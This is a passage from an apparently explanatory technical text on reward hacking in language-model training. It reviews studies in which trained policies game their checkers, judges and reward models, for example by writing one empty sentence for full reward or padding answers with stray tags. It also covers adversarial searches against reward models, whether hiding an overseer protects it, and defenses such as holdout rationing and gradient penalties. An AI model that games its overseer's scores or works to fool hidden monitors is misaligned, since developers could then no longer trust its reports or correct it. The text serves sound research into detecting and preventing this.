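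The researchers also made the checker accept any response that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, a polite opening word left accuracy at 64.3%, while a word associated with programming reduced it from 85.6% to 0.6%. With the programming word, the policy began writing code and making up the result. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

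Randomness also helps an optimizer that needs to succeed only once. If a judge wrongly accepts a certain bad answer one time in ten, an agent that can resubmit it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through. A judge without randomness would return the same verdict all 20 times. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness can directly increase a defense's vulnerability to repeated attacks, and that defenses often don't need it to be robust.

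### Stronger and adaptive attacks

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better attack might succeed. Uesato and colleagues defined a model's *obscurity* to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst-case error and the error that the attack finds. They estimated it for five image defenses by trying stronger attacks.

| Defense | Accuracy in the original type of test | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried |
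|---|---|---|
| Moving images toward typical ones with a generative model | 75% | under 10% |
| Learned denoiser | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | about 1% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | 47% |

A gradient-free search broke the first and fourth. Ordinary gradient descent through the whole system was enough to break the denoiser, since the original test had only used images built to fool the undefended classifier. The exception was adversarial training, which kept 51% accuracy under the gradient-free search. That search succeeded where gradient descent had failed on only 0.2% of images. Agreement between two different kinds of search is better evidence of robustness than either alone, though it isn't proof. Gradient-free search also needs far more computation than gradient descent, so a small trial that fails to break a defense is weak evidence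 that the defense is robust.

A test should also use an *adaptive attack*, which an attacker designs after the defense is final and with full knowledge of it. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that flags statistically unusual images. It caught 99.7% of adversarial images made without regard to the detector, but none of those that were also optimized to look normal. The equivalent test for an overseer that filters out suspicious responses is to train a policy that earns reward only for responses that pass the filter.

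For a randomized defense, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends first running the attack with the random choices held fixed. If the attack fails, it is probably broken. Once it works, the tester gradually restores the randomness and checks that the success rate begins to fall.

### The five-sign checklist

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defense is obfuscating its gradients:

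1. Attacks that take a single step do better than attacks that take many.
2. Attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with it.
3. Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail sometimes.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none.
5. Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

In each of these signs, an attack with more information or freedom does no better than one with less, which suggests that the stronger attack's search is stuck. The pixel-encoding defense showed the second sign in its designers' own results. Its accuracy was 80% under gradient attacks but 67% on images made to fool a different model.

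Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but later researchers began to treat passing it as proof that a defense was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) described a counterexample, a defense that adds noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. In one setting, an adversarially trained classifier had 50.9% accuracy under attack without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged 25 gradient samples at each step, the second figure fell to 44.5%, so the noise had lowered robustness by about six points instead of raising it. The same reversal appeared in all 16 versions they tested with a multi-step attack. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but caution that even this may not catch every case.

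### Search budgets and gradient-free attacks on reward models

Reward models are vulnerable to searches that use no gradients. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, chose 100 prompts on which every reward model they compared ranked the correct response above three rejected ones. They then edited each rejected response, up to 512 times, until it outscored the correct one. One search used the reward model's gradients to propose token swaps. Another used a separate language model to propose words that fit the context. Both kept whichever candidates scored highest.

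Against a reward model with no special defense, the gradient-guided search succeeded in 95.3% of cases and averaged 93.8 edits. The search without gradients succeeded in 99.3% of cases and averaged 48.6 edits. These averages count each failed search as 512 edits. Without the failures, the averages are about 73 and 45, so the gap is smaller but remains.

This looks like the second sign on the checklist, but it doesn't show that the reward model's gradients are obfuscated, because the searches differ in more than gradient access. Gradient-guided swaps rely on a linear estimate of a new token's effect, which can be poor when the old and new words are unrelated, and they tend to produce nonsense. The language model's swaps read more naturally and may be closer to the text the reward model learned from. Giving both searches the same candidate words would make the comparison cleaner. Even so, someone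 who had tested this reward model only with gradients would have underestimated how easy it is to fool.

A small search budget can also make a model look more robust than it is. Tamber and colleagues tested this on retrievers, which score how well a passage answers a search query, rather than on reward models. They ran attacks using simple character and word edits at two budgets, the larger of which examined about 16 times as many candidates. Against an undefended retriever, the success rate was 72.2% at the smaller budget and 99.7% at the larger. Adversarial training against these edits seemed to nearly solve the problem at the smaller budget, where attacks succeeded 9.3% of the time, but the larger budget raised that rate to 78.0%.

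The effect is milder for unit tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an attacker that got a known-incorrect patch past the tests on 18.4% of software tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. A policy's budget is the number of responses it samples during training, so an overseer that stays accurate in a short run may still fail in a longer one.

### Process reward models under three levels of pressure

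A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the whole. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three such models, two from Skywork and one from Qwen, under increasing pressure.

At the first level, the researchers edited solutions without searching for scoring errors, and measured how the two larger models' scores changed. Rephrasing or padding a solution barely changed its score, which is the desired result. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average but the Skywork model's by only 0.15.

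The second level was a gradient search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On the smallest Skywork model, the search raised the average score on eight held-out solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. On the larger Skywork model, the gain was at most 0.07. The search failed on the Qwen model, where adding 100 tokens lowered the held-out score from 0.29 to 0.25. Even the solutions used in the search ended with a score of 0.44, compared with 0.66 when nothing was added. Because the search did worse than adding nothing, its result isn't a reliable estimate of the Qwen model's worst case.

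Finally, they trained a small language model on competition mathematics using only a process reward model's scores. With the Qwen reward model, which had resisted the gradient search, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy dropped to 0%. The policy had learned to write one sentence announcing a solution and then stop. The Qwen model scores a response by its worst step, so a response with no mathematics has no faulty step to lower its score. The gradient search could not have found this exploit because it could only add tokens to a flawed solution, not delete the flaws.

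Training against the smallest Skywork model raised the reward from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. To see how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy scored 0.25, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain.

The training problems were very hard for a model of this size, and it rarely produced a correct solution that training could reinforce. The runs therefore show that these rewards can rise without any gain in accuracy, but not how the same overseers would perform on problems the policy can sometimes solve.

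### Rewarding a policy for fooling its overseer

Ordinary training may miss an exploit by chance, or because honest work scores nearly as well. A harsher test rewards the policy for exploiting the overseer. The policy receives the weak overseer's score plus a bonus that grows with the gap between that score and the gold reward, which is the score from a more reliable reference overseer. This makes the gold reward part of the training objective. The bonus is zero when the two scores agree, so a policy facing a sound overseer has nothing extra to gain.

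Researchers tried this with a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter language model, gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it reaches a forbidden one. The true score is the number of good words it guessed. With a flawless overseer, the policy's true score averaged 3.29. The researchers then used an overseer that checked only two of the four forbidden words.

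Under ordinary training, that overseer gave the policy a score of 4.22 when the true score was 2.78. With the bonus, the true score fell by more than a third, to 1.73, while the overseer's score fell only slightly, to 4.00.

The test also distinguished good oversight from bad. In another version, a second model learned to point out forbidden words that the clue might trigger, and the overseer only had to check its objections. This made up for the overseer's carelessness, and the bonus lowered the true score only slightly, from 2.95 to 2.87.

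The same version did not correct an overseer that misjudged how similar some forbidden words were to the clue. The trained policy's results barely showed this, with its true score falling only from 2.60 to 2.40 when the researchers added the bonus. A simple search, which sampled clues at random and kept the one with the highest reward, saw its true score fall from 2.25 to 1.16. The trained policy had therefore left most of the weakness unused, even though it had a direct incentive to fool its overseer.

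## Whether hiding the overseer's weights protects it

A developer can run an overseer on a separate server and send only its scores to the training software. Neither the optimizer nor an agent can then read the overseer's weights, but the overseer still makes the same errors. How much secrecy helps depends on what the developer withholds and how many scores the optimizer gets.

### What a developer can withhold

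| Withheld | What the optimizer loses | What the optimizer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Gradients, and a private copy to query without limit | Learn from the scores |
| Scores | Direct evidence of the overseer's errors | Practice on a similar model |
| Prompt or rubric | An exact replica of a judge that runs on a public model | Learn from the scores what the rubric rewards |
| Existence of a defense | A reason to practice on a defended model | Guess |

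The prompt can matter as much as the weights, because many judges are public models with private instructions. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had several judges grade the same computer programs under a strict prompt and a lenient one. Judges from the Llama and Mistral families rejected too many programs under the strict prompt and accepted far too many under the lenient one. An outsider who had the right model but used the wrong prompt would therefore have a poor replica of the judge.

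If an overseer supplies the training reward, the training algorithm needs its scores. Hiding the scores from the policy's input makes little difference, because each update still changes the policy's weights according to them.

### How much the scores reveal

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how quickly a policy can find a judge's errors from scores alone. Wang used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A frozen judge read each solution without a reference answer, and the reward was based on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

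The share of the smaller policy's test answers that a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's test accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average test accuracy never rose by more than 0.04. For the smaller policy, the lack of a larger gain is weak evidence against the judges, because that policy made no clear gain even when Wang rewarded correct answers directly. The larger policy gained about five points with that reward.

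The smaller policy needed about 19 training steps, or roughly 1,200 scores at 64 responses per step, to move the weakest Qwen judge halfway from its initial error rate to accepting every wrong answer. Against a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, three of four runs did not reach that point in 150 steps or more. Both judges' weights were hidden from the policy, so hiding them can't explain the difference.

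Selection can exploit a judge even without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let the same model, acting as judge, choose among them. With one candidate per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. With 16 candidates, the gap grew to 0.59, while the true pass rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

### The reward inside a trained policy

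Training also leaves a record of the scores in the policy. With its normalizing constant written out, the earlier formula for the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x),$$

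and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this identity to train policies on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, which makes it too expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. It cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

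$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right].$$

Leaving out $Z(x)$ loses no useful information. Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the same is true of the optimal policy.

The identity recovers the overseer's error in the earlier example of a flawed style. The overseer overrated the style by one point, and at $\beta = 0.1$ its frequency rose from 0.1% to 95.7%. The logarithm of the ratio of the new frequency to the old is 6.86. All other answers together fell from 99.9% to 4.3%, which gives a logarithm of −3.14. The difference is 10, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives exactly one point. Anyone who could read both models' probabilities could calculate this error without querying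 the overseer, and could get the ranking right even without knowing $\beta$.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct a reward from sampled text, even without the probabilities. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and several from its starting model, then train a new network to give the trained model's response the highest score. The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones in every setting they tested. Policies trained on the reconstructions won close to half of their comparisons with the original policies. Beigi and colleagues intend the method for auditing, to help developers find which features a policy has learned to exploit. But an outsider with access to both models could use it to build a stand-in for a secret overseer.

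### Limits of the implicit reward

In practice, training stops before the optimum, so the log ratio reflects only what the policy has learned of the overseer's reward. If the policy never sampled an exploit, the overseer never scored it, and the log ratio contains no direct evidence of the score it would have received. The identity also assumes a KL penalty, which Wang's runs didn't use. Beigi and colleagues add that different rewards can produce the same policy.

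A log ratio can also generalize badly to new wording. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models, which use the log ratio as the reward, with ordinary reward models that had the same starting models, training data and loss. In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the ordinary models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, which means they ranked nearly every pair backwards.

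This happens because a language model's probabilities for the next token must add up to one, so making one expression of agreement more likely takes probability from other words that could have appeared there, including its synonyms. An ordinary reward model instead scores the network's internal representation of the response, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings.

On more realistic data, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards again did worse than ordinary ones when responses were paraphrased or translated. When the researchers switched from general chat to math or code, implicit rewards did as well or better. These models learned from fixed comparisons. The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a policy trains on many wordings of its own. The reconstruction by Beigi and colleagues may also avoid some of the problem, because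 their new network computes its score from an internal representation, as an ordinary reward model does.

Another experiment suggests that a policy can contain information about good answers that it can't use to generate them. Razin and colleagues trained a language model on graphs to prefer routes that visit every point once and return to the start. Its log ratio distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new graphs, yet the model couldn't generate a single valid route. Similarly, a policy's log ratio might rank exploits correctly even if the policy almost never writes them, and someone with a better search method could then find them.

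### Evidence on transfer between overseers

If an output that fools one overseer also fools another, an optimizer can attack an overseer with hidden weights by finding outputs that fool a public one. The evidence for such transfer is mixed.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that attacks on one reward model transferred little to others. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low. According to human raters, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% against a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% against a 340-billion-parameter one. The attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and there was no transfer between the two Nemotron models. Skywork overrated responses that repeated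 the prompt, the smaller Nemotron overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one overrated text without punctuation.

The method partly explains this result. In the attacks on Skywork and on the larger Nemotron, the second reward model was the smaller Nemotron. The attacking policy therefore got more reward for responses that the smaller Nemotron scored low, which made the attacks less likely to transfer to that model. This doesn't explain why attacks on the smaller Nemotron failed against the larger one, because the second model in that case was a different, in-house reward model.

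Zhou's experiment had no such term. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers and was trained on those verdicts. An answer format that suppressed reasoning kept accuracy at about 20%. Zhou then gave the model's wrong answers from before and after training to judges that were not used in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
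|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48% | 57% |

Training raised every judge's acceptance of wrong answers, most among the Qwen models and least for Llama. The differences between families are hard to interpret because Gemma already accepted three quarters of the wrong answers, so its rate could not rise much. As a share of the wrong answers each judge initially rejected, Gemma's increase was larger than that of either outside Qwen judge. Much of the overlap between judges also existed before training, when all five accepted about half or more of the wrong answers.

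Wang's results fall in between. Wrong answers that fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those that fooled the two stronger Qwen judges partly fooled it. Wang found no sign that the weakest judge was being fooled by crude mistakes that other judges notice, which could have explained the difference. Arithmetic slips were about as common under the weakest judge as under the strongest.

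Zhou's result probably differs from that of Bukharin and colleagues because the two methods rewarded different things. Adv-RM rewarded disagreement between two models, which favors errors that only one of them makes. Zhou rewarded any answer the judge accepted, and the easiest way to get a wrong answer accepted is to make it plausible, which works on other judges too. Ordinary training is closer to Zhou's set-up because it doesn't reward disagreement. It can still lead a policy to exploit either shared errors or errors specific to its overseer, so a secret overseer's differences from public models give it some protection, but a developer can't count on it.

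### Why shared training should increase transfer

Transfer depends on the overlap between two overseers' errors. In the linear example from earlier, the overseer's reward was $w = v + e$, with a true reward $v$ of length 1 and an error $e$ of length 2 at right angles to it. Suppose a secret overseer has the reward $w' = v + e'$, with an error of the same length that is also at right angles to $v$, and let $c$ be the cosine between $e$ and $e'$. A step of length $d$ along $w$ then changes the secret overseer's score by

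$$\frac{w \cdot w'}{\lVert w \rVert}\,d = \frac{1 + 4c}{\sqrt5}\,d.$$

The true reward rises by $0.45d$ in every case. If the errors are unrelated, $c = 0$ and the secret overseer's score also rises by $0.45d$. At $c = 0.5$ it rises by $1.34d$, three times the true gain. At $c = 1$ it rises by $2.24d$, and the secret overseer overstates the gain as much as the public one does.

Shared training should raise $c$. Two overseers that start from the same language model begin with the same internal features. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and their preference data may come from the same datasets or from labels written by the same few large models. If a shared dataset favored long answers, both overseers would learn that bias. This is also the argument for varying the pretraining of the models in an ensemble.

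Zhou gives a similar explanation, that judges shown an answer without a reference all respond to how plausible it looks. In the main experiment, judges from three families unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers after training, only 17% more than the roughly 497 expected if their errors had been independent. The excess is small partly because each judge accepted so many wrong answers that large overlaps were likely by chance. None of these experiments varied only pretraining, so its share of the effect is unknown.

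### Where secrecy does help

Secrecy helps most against an attacker who gets few attempts and no feedback. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) studied this case with nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. The attacker uses a substitute model to build an adversarial image, then submits it once to a target it has never queried. Some targets had defenses such as adversarial training.

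Attacks worked best when the substitute matched the target. In one case, an attack lowered the accuracy of defended targets by 3.4 points when built on an undefended substitute and by 17.2 points when built on a defended one. An attacker therefore has a strong reason to find out whether the target is defended.

Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much that knowledge helps an attacker. In one version of the game, attacker and defender choose their models at the same time. In the other, the attacker chooses after seeing whether the defender's model is defended. The target's error rates for that attack on ImageNet, a large image dataset, were as follows.

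| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended substitute | 34.8% | 36.4% |

A defender who must reveal which model is in use does best with a defended model, which gives an error rate of 36.4%. A defender who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by using an undefended model about 22% of the time. The attacker then can't reliably match the substitute model to the target, and the error rate is 36.1% whichever substitute the attacker uses.

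Revealing the defender's choice of model made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, the defender lost 0.18 points from revealing the model on ImageNet and nothing on the other dataset. Secrecy helps little because a defended model is usually the defender's best choice, so a sensible attacker would assume the defender is using one anyway.

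### A secret key with a proof

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, designed a classifier whose security depends on a secret, the way encryption depends on a key. The training data and the algorithm can be public as long as a table of random bits stays hidden.

The developer flips a coin for each class to assign it to one of two groups, then trains a classifier to tell the groups apart. Repeating this $M$ times with fresh coin flips gives every class its own code of $M$ bits. To classify an image, the system collects the $M$ outputs and finds the class with the closest code. If more than a small fraction $r$ of the outputs differ from that code, the system abstains.

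The codes of any two classes differ in about half of their bits. To turn a cat into a dog, an attacker has to flip nearly all of those bits and leave the others alone, without knowing which classes each classifier has grouped together. Let $\delta$ be the chance that the attacker's change fails to flip a single classifier that separates the two classes. If $r$ is below $\delta/2$, the attacker's chance of success $\varepsilon$ satisfies

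$$\varepsilon < \exp\!\left(-2M\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2} - r\right)^2\right).$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, the bound is about 11% for 50 classifiers and about 0.01% for 200.

The guarantee assumes that no permitted change flips these random classifiers too reliably. Shi and colleagues tested this assumption but didn't prove it. It held for most pairs of classes in their image dataset, but many images could be pushed toward the frog class. The proof also counts abstaining as a success for the defender, and it covers only attackers who send one batch of queries, which they must choose before seeing any answers. In experiments the system also held up against ten rounds of queries, though not against attacks that make tens of thousands of queries one after another, which Shi and colleagues exclude.

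Reward training is much closer to the case the proof excludes. A 150-step run of Wang's makes 9,600 queries, and after the first step, each batch of 64 comes from a policy that earlier scores have changed. A secret key could protect a classifier that answers queries from a few strangers, but the proof doesn't show that it would protect an overseer that scores a policy throughout training.

### Holding an overseer out for evaluation

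A developer can instead keep a second overseer out of the reward and use it only to check the policy from time to time, so its scores don't affect the updates. In the linear example, if the held-out overseer's errors are unrelated to the training overseer's, it measures the true gain exactly, even though it is just as inaccurate. A widening gap between the two overseers' scores would then be a sign of reward hacking.

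That argument fails if the hidden judge shares errors with the judges used in training. Zhou trained a policy to satisfy judges from three families at once, then checked it with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that had never supplied reward. The share of wrong answers this judge accepted rose from 56% to 85%, while the policy's true accuracy did not change. A developer relying on the held-out judge would have seen an apparent improvement. Wang cites a similar case in which policies trained with reasoning judges did well with a separate judge partly by producing adversarial outputs.

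Keeping an overseer's weights secret helps more when the overseer is held out than when it supplies rewards. The developer can limit how many queries a model on a separate server answers, but someone with a private copy can query it as often as they like without anyone else knowing.

### The cost of each answer

Rationing the use of a held-out overseer matters because developers act on its scores. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies of equal quality and keeps the one with the highest held-out score. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Although no policy trained on that overseer, choosing the highest score favors policies that it overrates, much as best-of-$n$ sampling favors overrated responses.

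Statisticians have the same problem when they use one dataset to test a series of hypotheses, each suggested by the previous result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst reuse a holdout set more times before overfitting to it. The analyst asks for an average over the data, such as a model's accuracy. The algorithm calculates it on both the training set and the holdout set, and if the two values roughly agree, it returns the training value. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget $B$. The algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out.

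With $n$ examples in the holdout set and a noise level of $\sigma$, replacing any one example changes the probability of any given series of answers by at most a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma n}\right).$$

This property is called differential privacy. If no single example has much influence on the answers, the analyst can't have learned much about the quirks of the sample. For 10,000 examples and a noise level of 0.01, a budget of 10 gives a factor of 1.22. A budget of 100 gives 7.4, a much weaker guarantee, and restoring the original factor would take 100,000 examples. For large budgets, a second version of the guarantee weakens only with the square root of $B$, but it has a small probability of failing.

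*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) also points to an argument based on how much information the overseer's answers contain. Each yes-or-no answer can at most double the number of policies a developer might end up with, so ten answers allow at most 1,024 final policies. If a held-out overseer had one chance in 100,000 of badly overrating any policy fixed in advance, it would have at most about a 1% chance of badly overrating the final one. With twenty answers, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. Using the overseer to choose one of 20 finished runs reveals only about 4.3 bits, whereas an overseer that supplies the reward answers thousands of times in a single run.

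Both arguments concern errors that would be unlikely if the policy had been chosen without using the overseer. Thresholdout protects against overfitting to a particular sample of prompts or labels. If a held-out judge overrates confident writing on every prompt, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If the training overseer shares that error, the policy may already be exploiting it before the developer first queries the held-out judge.

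Thresholdout uses up its budget only when the training and holdout sets disagree, but those disagreements are what a developer watching for reward hacking needs to detect. A developer might respond to each warning by adjusting the training reward and retraining until the warnings stop. They may stop because the policy has improved, or because the developer has selected a reward whose errors the held-out overseer shares. Only a measure that played no part in those decisions, such as fresh human judgments, can distinguish the two.

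## Smooth reward landscapes and gradient penalties

Two answers with nearly the same meaning usually deserve nearly the same score. If an overseer scores one much higher, the gap is more likely to reflect an error than a difference in quality. One hypothesis is that reward hacks tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the output causes a large change in proxy reward without a matching change in true quality. If so, training could avoid many hacks by favoring regions where the proxy reward is flat, even if nobody knows in advance what the hacks look like.

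The hypothesis assumes a limit on how fast true quality can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its values at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points. Suppose true reward has $L = 1$ and two outputs are 0.5 apart. Their true rewards differ by at most 0.5, so an overseer that scores them 3 points apart gets the difference wrong by at least 2.5.

### From a flat optimum to fewer errors

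Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connect the flatness of the policy's optimum to the overseer's accuracy there. Two outputs form a sharp pair if they are within a distance $\delta$ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. They show that a flat optimum produces few sharp pairs, and that each sharp pair implies an error in the proxy reward.

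An optimum is flat if moving the policy's weights by any small amount lowers the average proxy reward by at most $\hat L$. Ackermann and colleagues assume that outputs are points in a continuous space, and that the policy adds random noise $Z$ of fixed spread to a mean output set by its weights, so changing the weights only shifts the outputs. At a flat optimum, the outputs can therefore shift by up to some distance $D$ without losing much average proxy reward.

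This limits how steep the proxy can be near the policy's mean output. If the slope changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the slope at the mean is no greater than

$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{M D}{2} + M\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert.$$

At a distance $r$ from the mean, it is at most $G + Mr$. A sharp pair needs a slope above $K/\delta$ somewhere between its two outputs, so at least one of them must lie further from the mean than $r = (K/\delta - G)/M$. The probability $P$ that two sampled outputs form a sharp pair therefore satisfies

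$$P \le 2\Pr\big(\lVert Z\rVert > r\big).$$

A flatter optimum has a smaller $\hat L$, which lowers $G$, increases $r$ and reduces this limit on $P$.

The last step turns sharp pairs into errors. The true rewards of a sharp pair differ by at most $L\delta$, so under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers the first output with a probability between $1-\sigma(L\delta)$ and $\sigma(L\delta)$. The overseer's predicted probability is above $\sigma(K)$ or below $1-\sigma(K)$. If $K > L\delta$, the two probabilities are at least $\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)$ apart. The overseer's excess loss on the pair, compared with the true reward, is the KL divergence between them, which is never less than twice the squared gap. Averaging over all pairs gives

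$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

For $K = 3$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and $P = 0.1$, people prefer the higher-scoring output of a sharp pair at most 62% of the time, while the overseer predicts at least 95%. The lower bound on excess loss is $2(0.953-0.622)^2 \times 0.1 \approx 0.022$, compared with a total loss of 0.69 for an overseer that gives every response the same score. This bound is loose, and calculating the KL divergence exactly raises the minimum excess loss to about 0.052.

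The argument is not a guarantee. Flatness lowers the minimum loss that sharp pairs cause, but the actual loss can be large for other reasons. The argument also assumes fixed noise, whereas a language model can become almost deterministic. If it writes the same exploit every time, it samples no sharp pairs and the bound drops to zero. Text is also discrete, with no obvious distance between one response and another. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in a model's internal representation, but their proof covers only continuous outputs, so the case for using the method on text depends on experiments.

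### Penalizing the policy's gradient

*Gradient regularization* adds a penalty for steepness to the training loss. Let $\ell(\phi)$ be the loss for policy weights $\phi$, here the negative of the expected reward. The new objective is to minimize

$$\ell(\phi) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\nabla\ell(\phi)\rVert^2.$$

Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. The method estimates them by computing the ordinary gradient twice:

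$$g_1 = \nabla\ell(\phi), \qquad g_2 = \nabla\ell(\phi + \varepsilon g_1), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\left[g_1 + \gamma\,\frac{g_2-g_1}{\varepsilon}\right].$$

Moving from $\phi$ to $\phi + \varepsilon g_1$ slightly raises the loss and so lowers the reward. The more the gradient changes over that distance, the more curved the landscape is and the larger the correction to the ordinary update. In the math experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the $g_1$ terms cancelled and the update used only $g_2$, the gradient at $\phi + \varepsilon g_1$.

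The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, sharp or flat, so the penalty acts during the climb. It discourages climbing the steep slopes that lead to a sharp peak.

The method takes the gradient with respect to the policy's weights, so it needs only the overseer's scores. The penalty adds little computing time when both gradients use the same responses. In one set of runs, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

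Ackermann and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 policies with three kinds of reward. In the reward-model runs, GPT-4.1 Nano labeled the comparisons used to train the reward model and later judged the policy's responses against reference responses. The other two kinds gave points for format and correctness on GSM8K. One used a fixed rule to score correctness, and the other used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the right answer.

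| Reward and policy size | Untrained | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B (win rate) | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5B (win rate) | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3B (win rate) | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule, 0.5B (accuracy) | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B (accuracy) | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
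| Judge, 0.5B (accuracy) | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B (accuracy) | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The runs that used a judge as the reward give the clearest evidence on reward hacking. Without a penalty, the larger policy ended up far less accurate than before training. In the smaller policy's run, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then fell, as the policy filled its answers with stray brackets and tags. The gradient norm began to rise when the hacking began. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse, but both policies still finished 8 to 15 points less accurate than with the rule-based reward, so the judge's errors still lowered accuracy.

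The gains with rule-based rewards are weaker evidence. Ackermann and colleagues describe two problems in these experiments as reward hacking. On GSM8K, the policy trained without the gradient penalty concentrated on the easy formatting points. On MATH, a harder dataset, its accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after step 250, whereas with the penalty it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. But the rules made no scoring errors in these runs, so steadier optimization could explain the improvement without any change in how the policy exploits an overseer.

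In the synthetic runs with a gold reward model, a strong gradient penalty also lowered the overseer's loss on the policy's outputs below its starting value, so the overseer became more accurate on those outputs than it had been on the untrained policy's. Neither a KL penalty nor the next method achieved this.

### Reference resets

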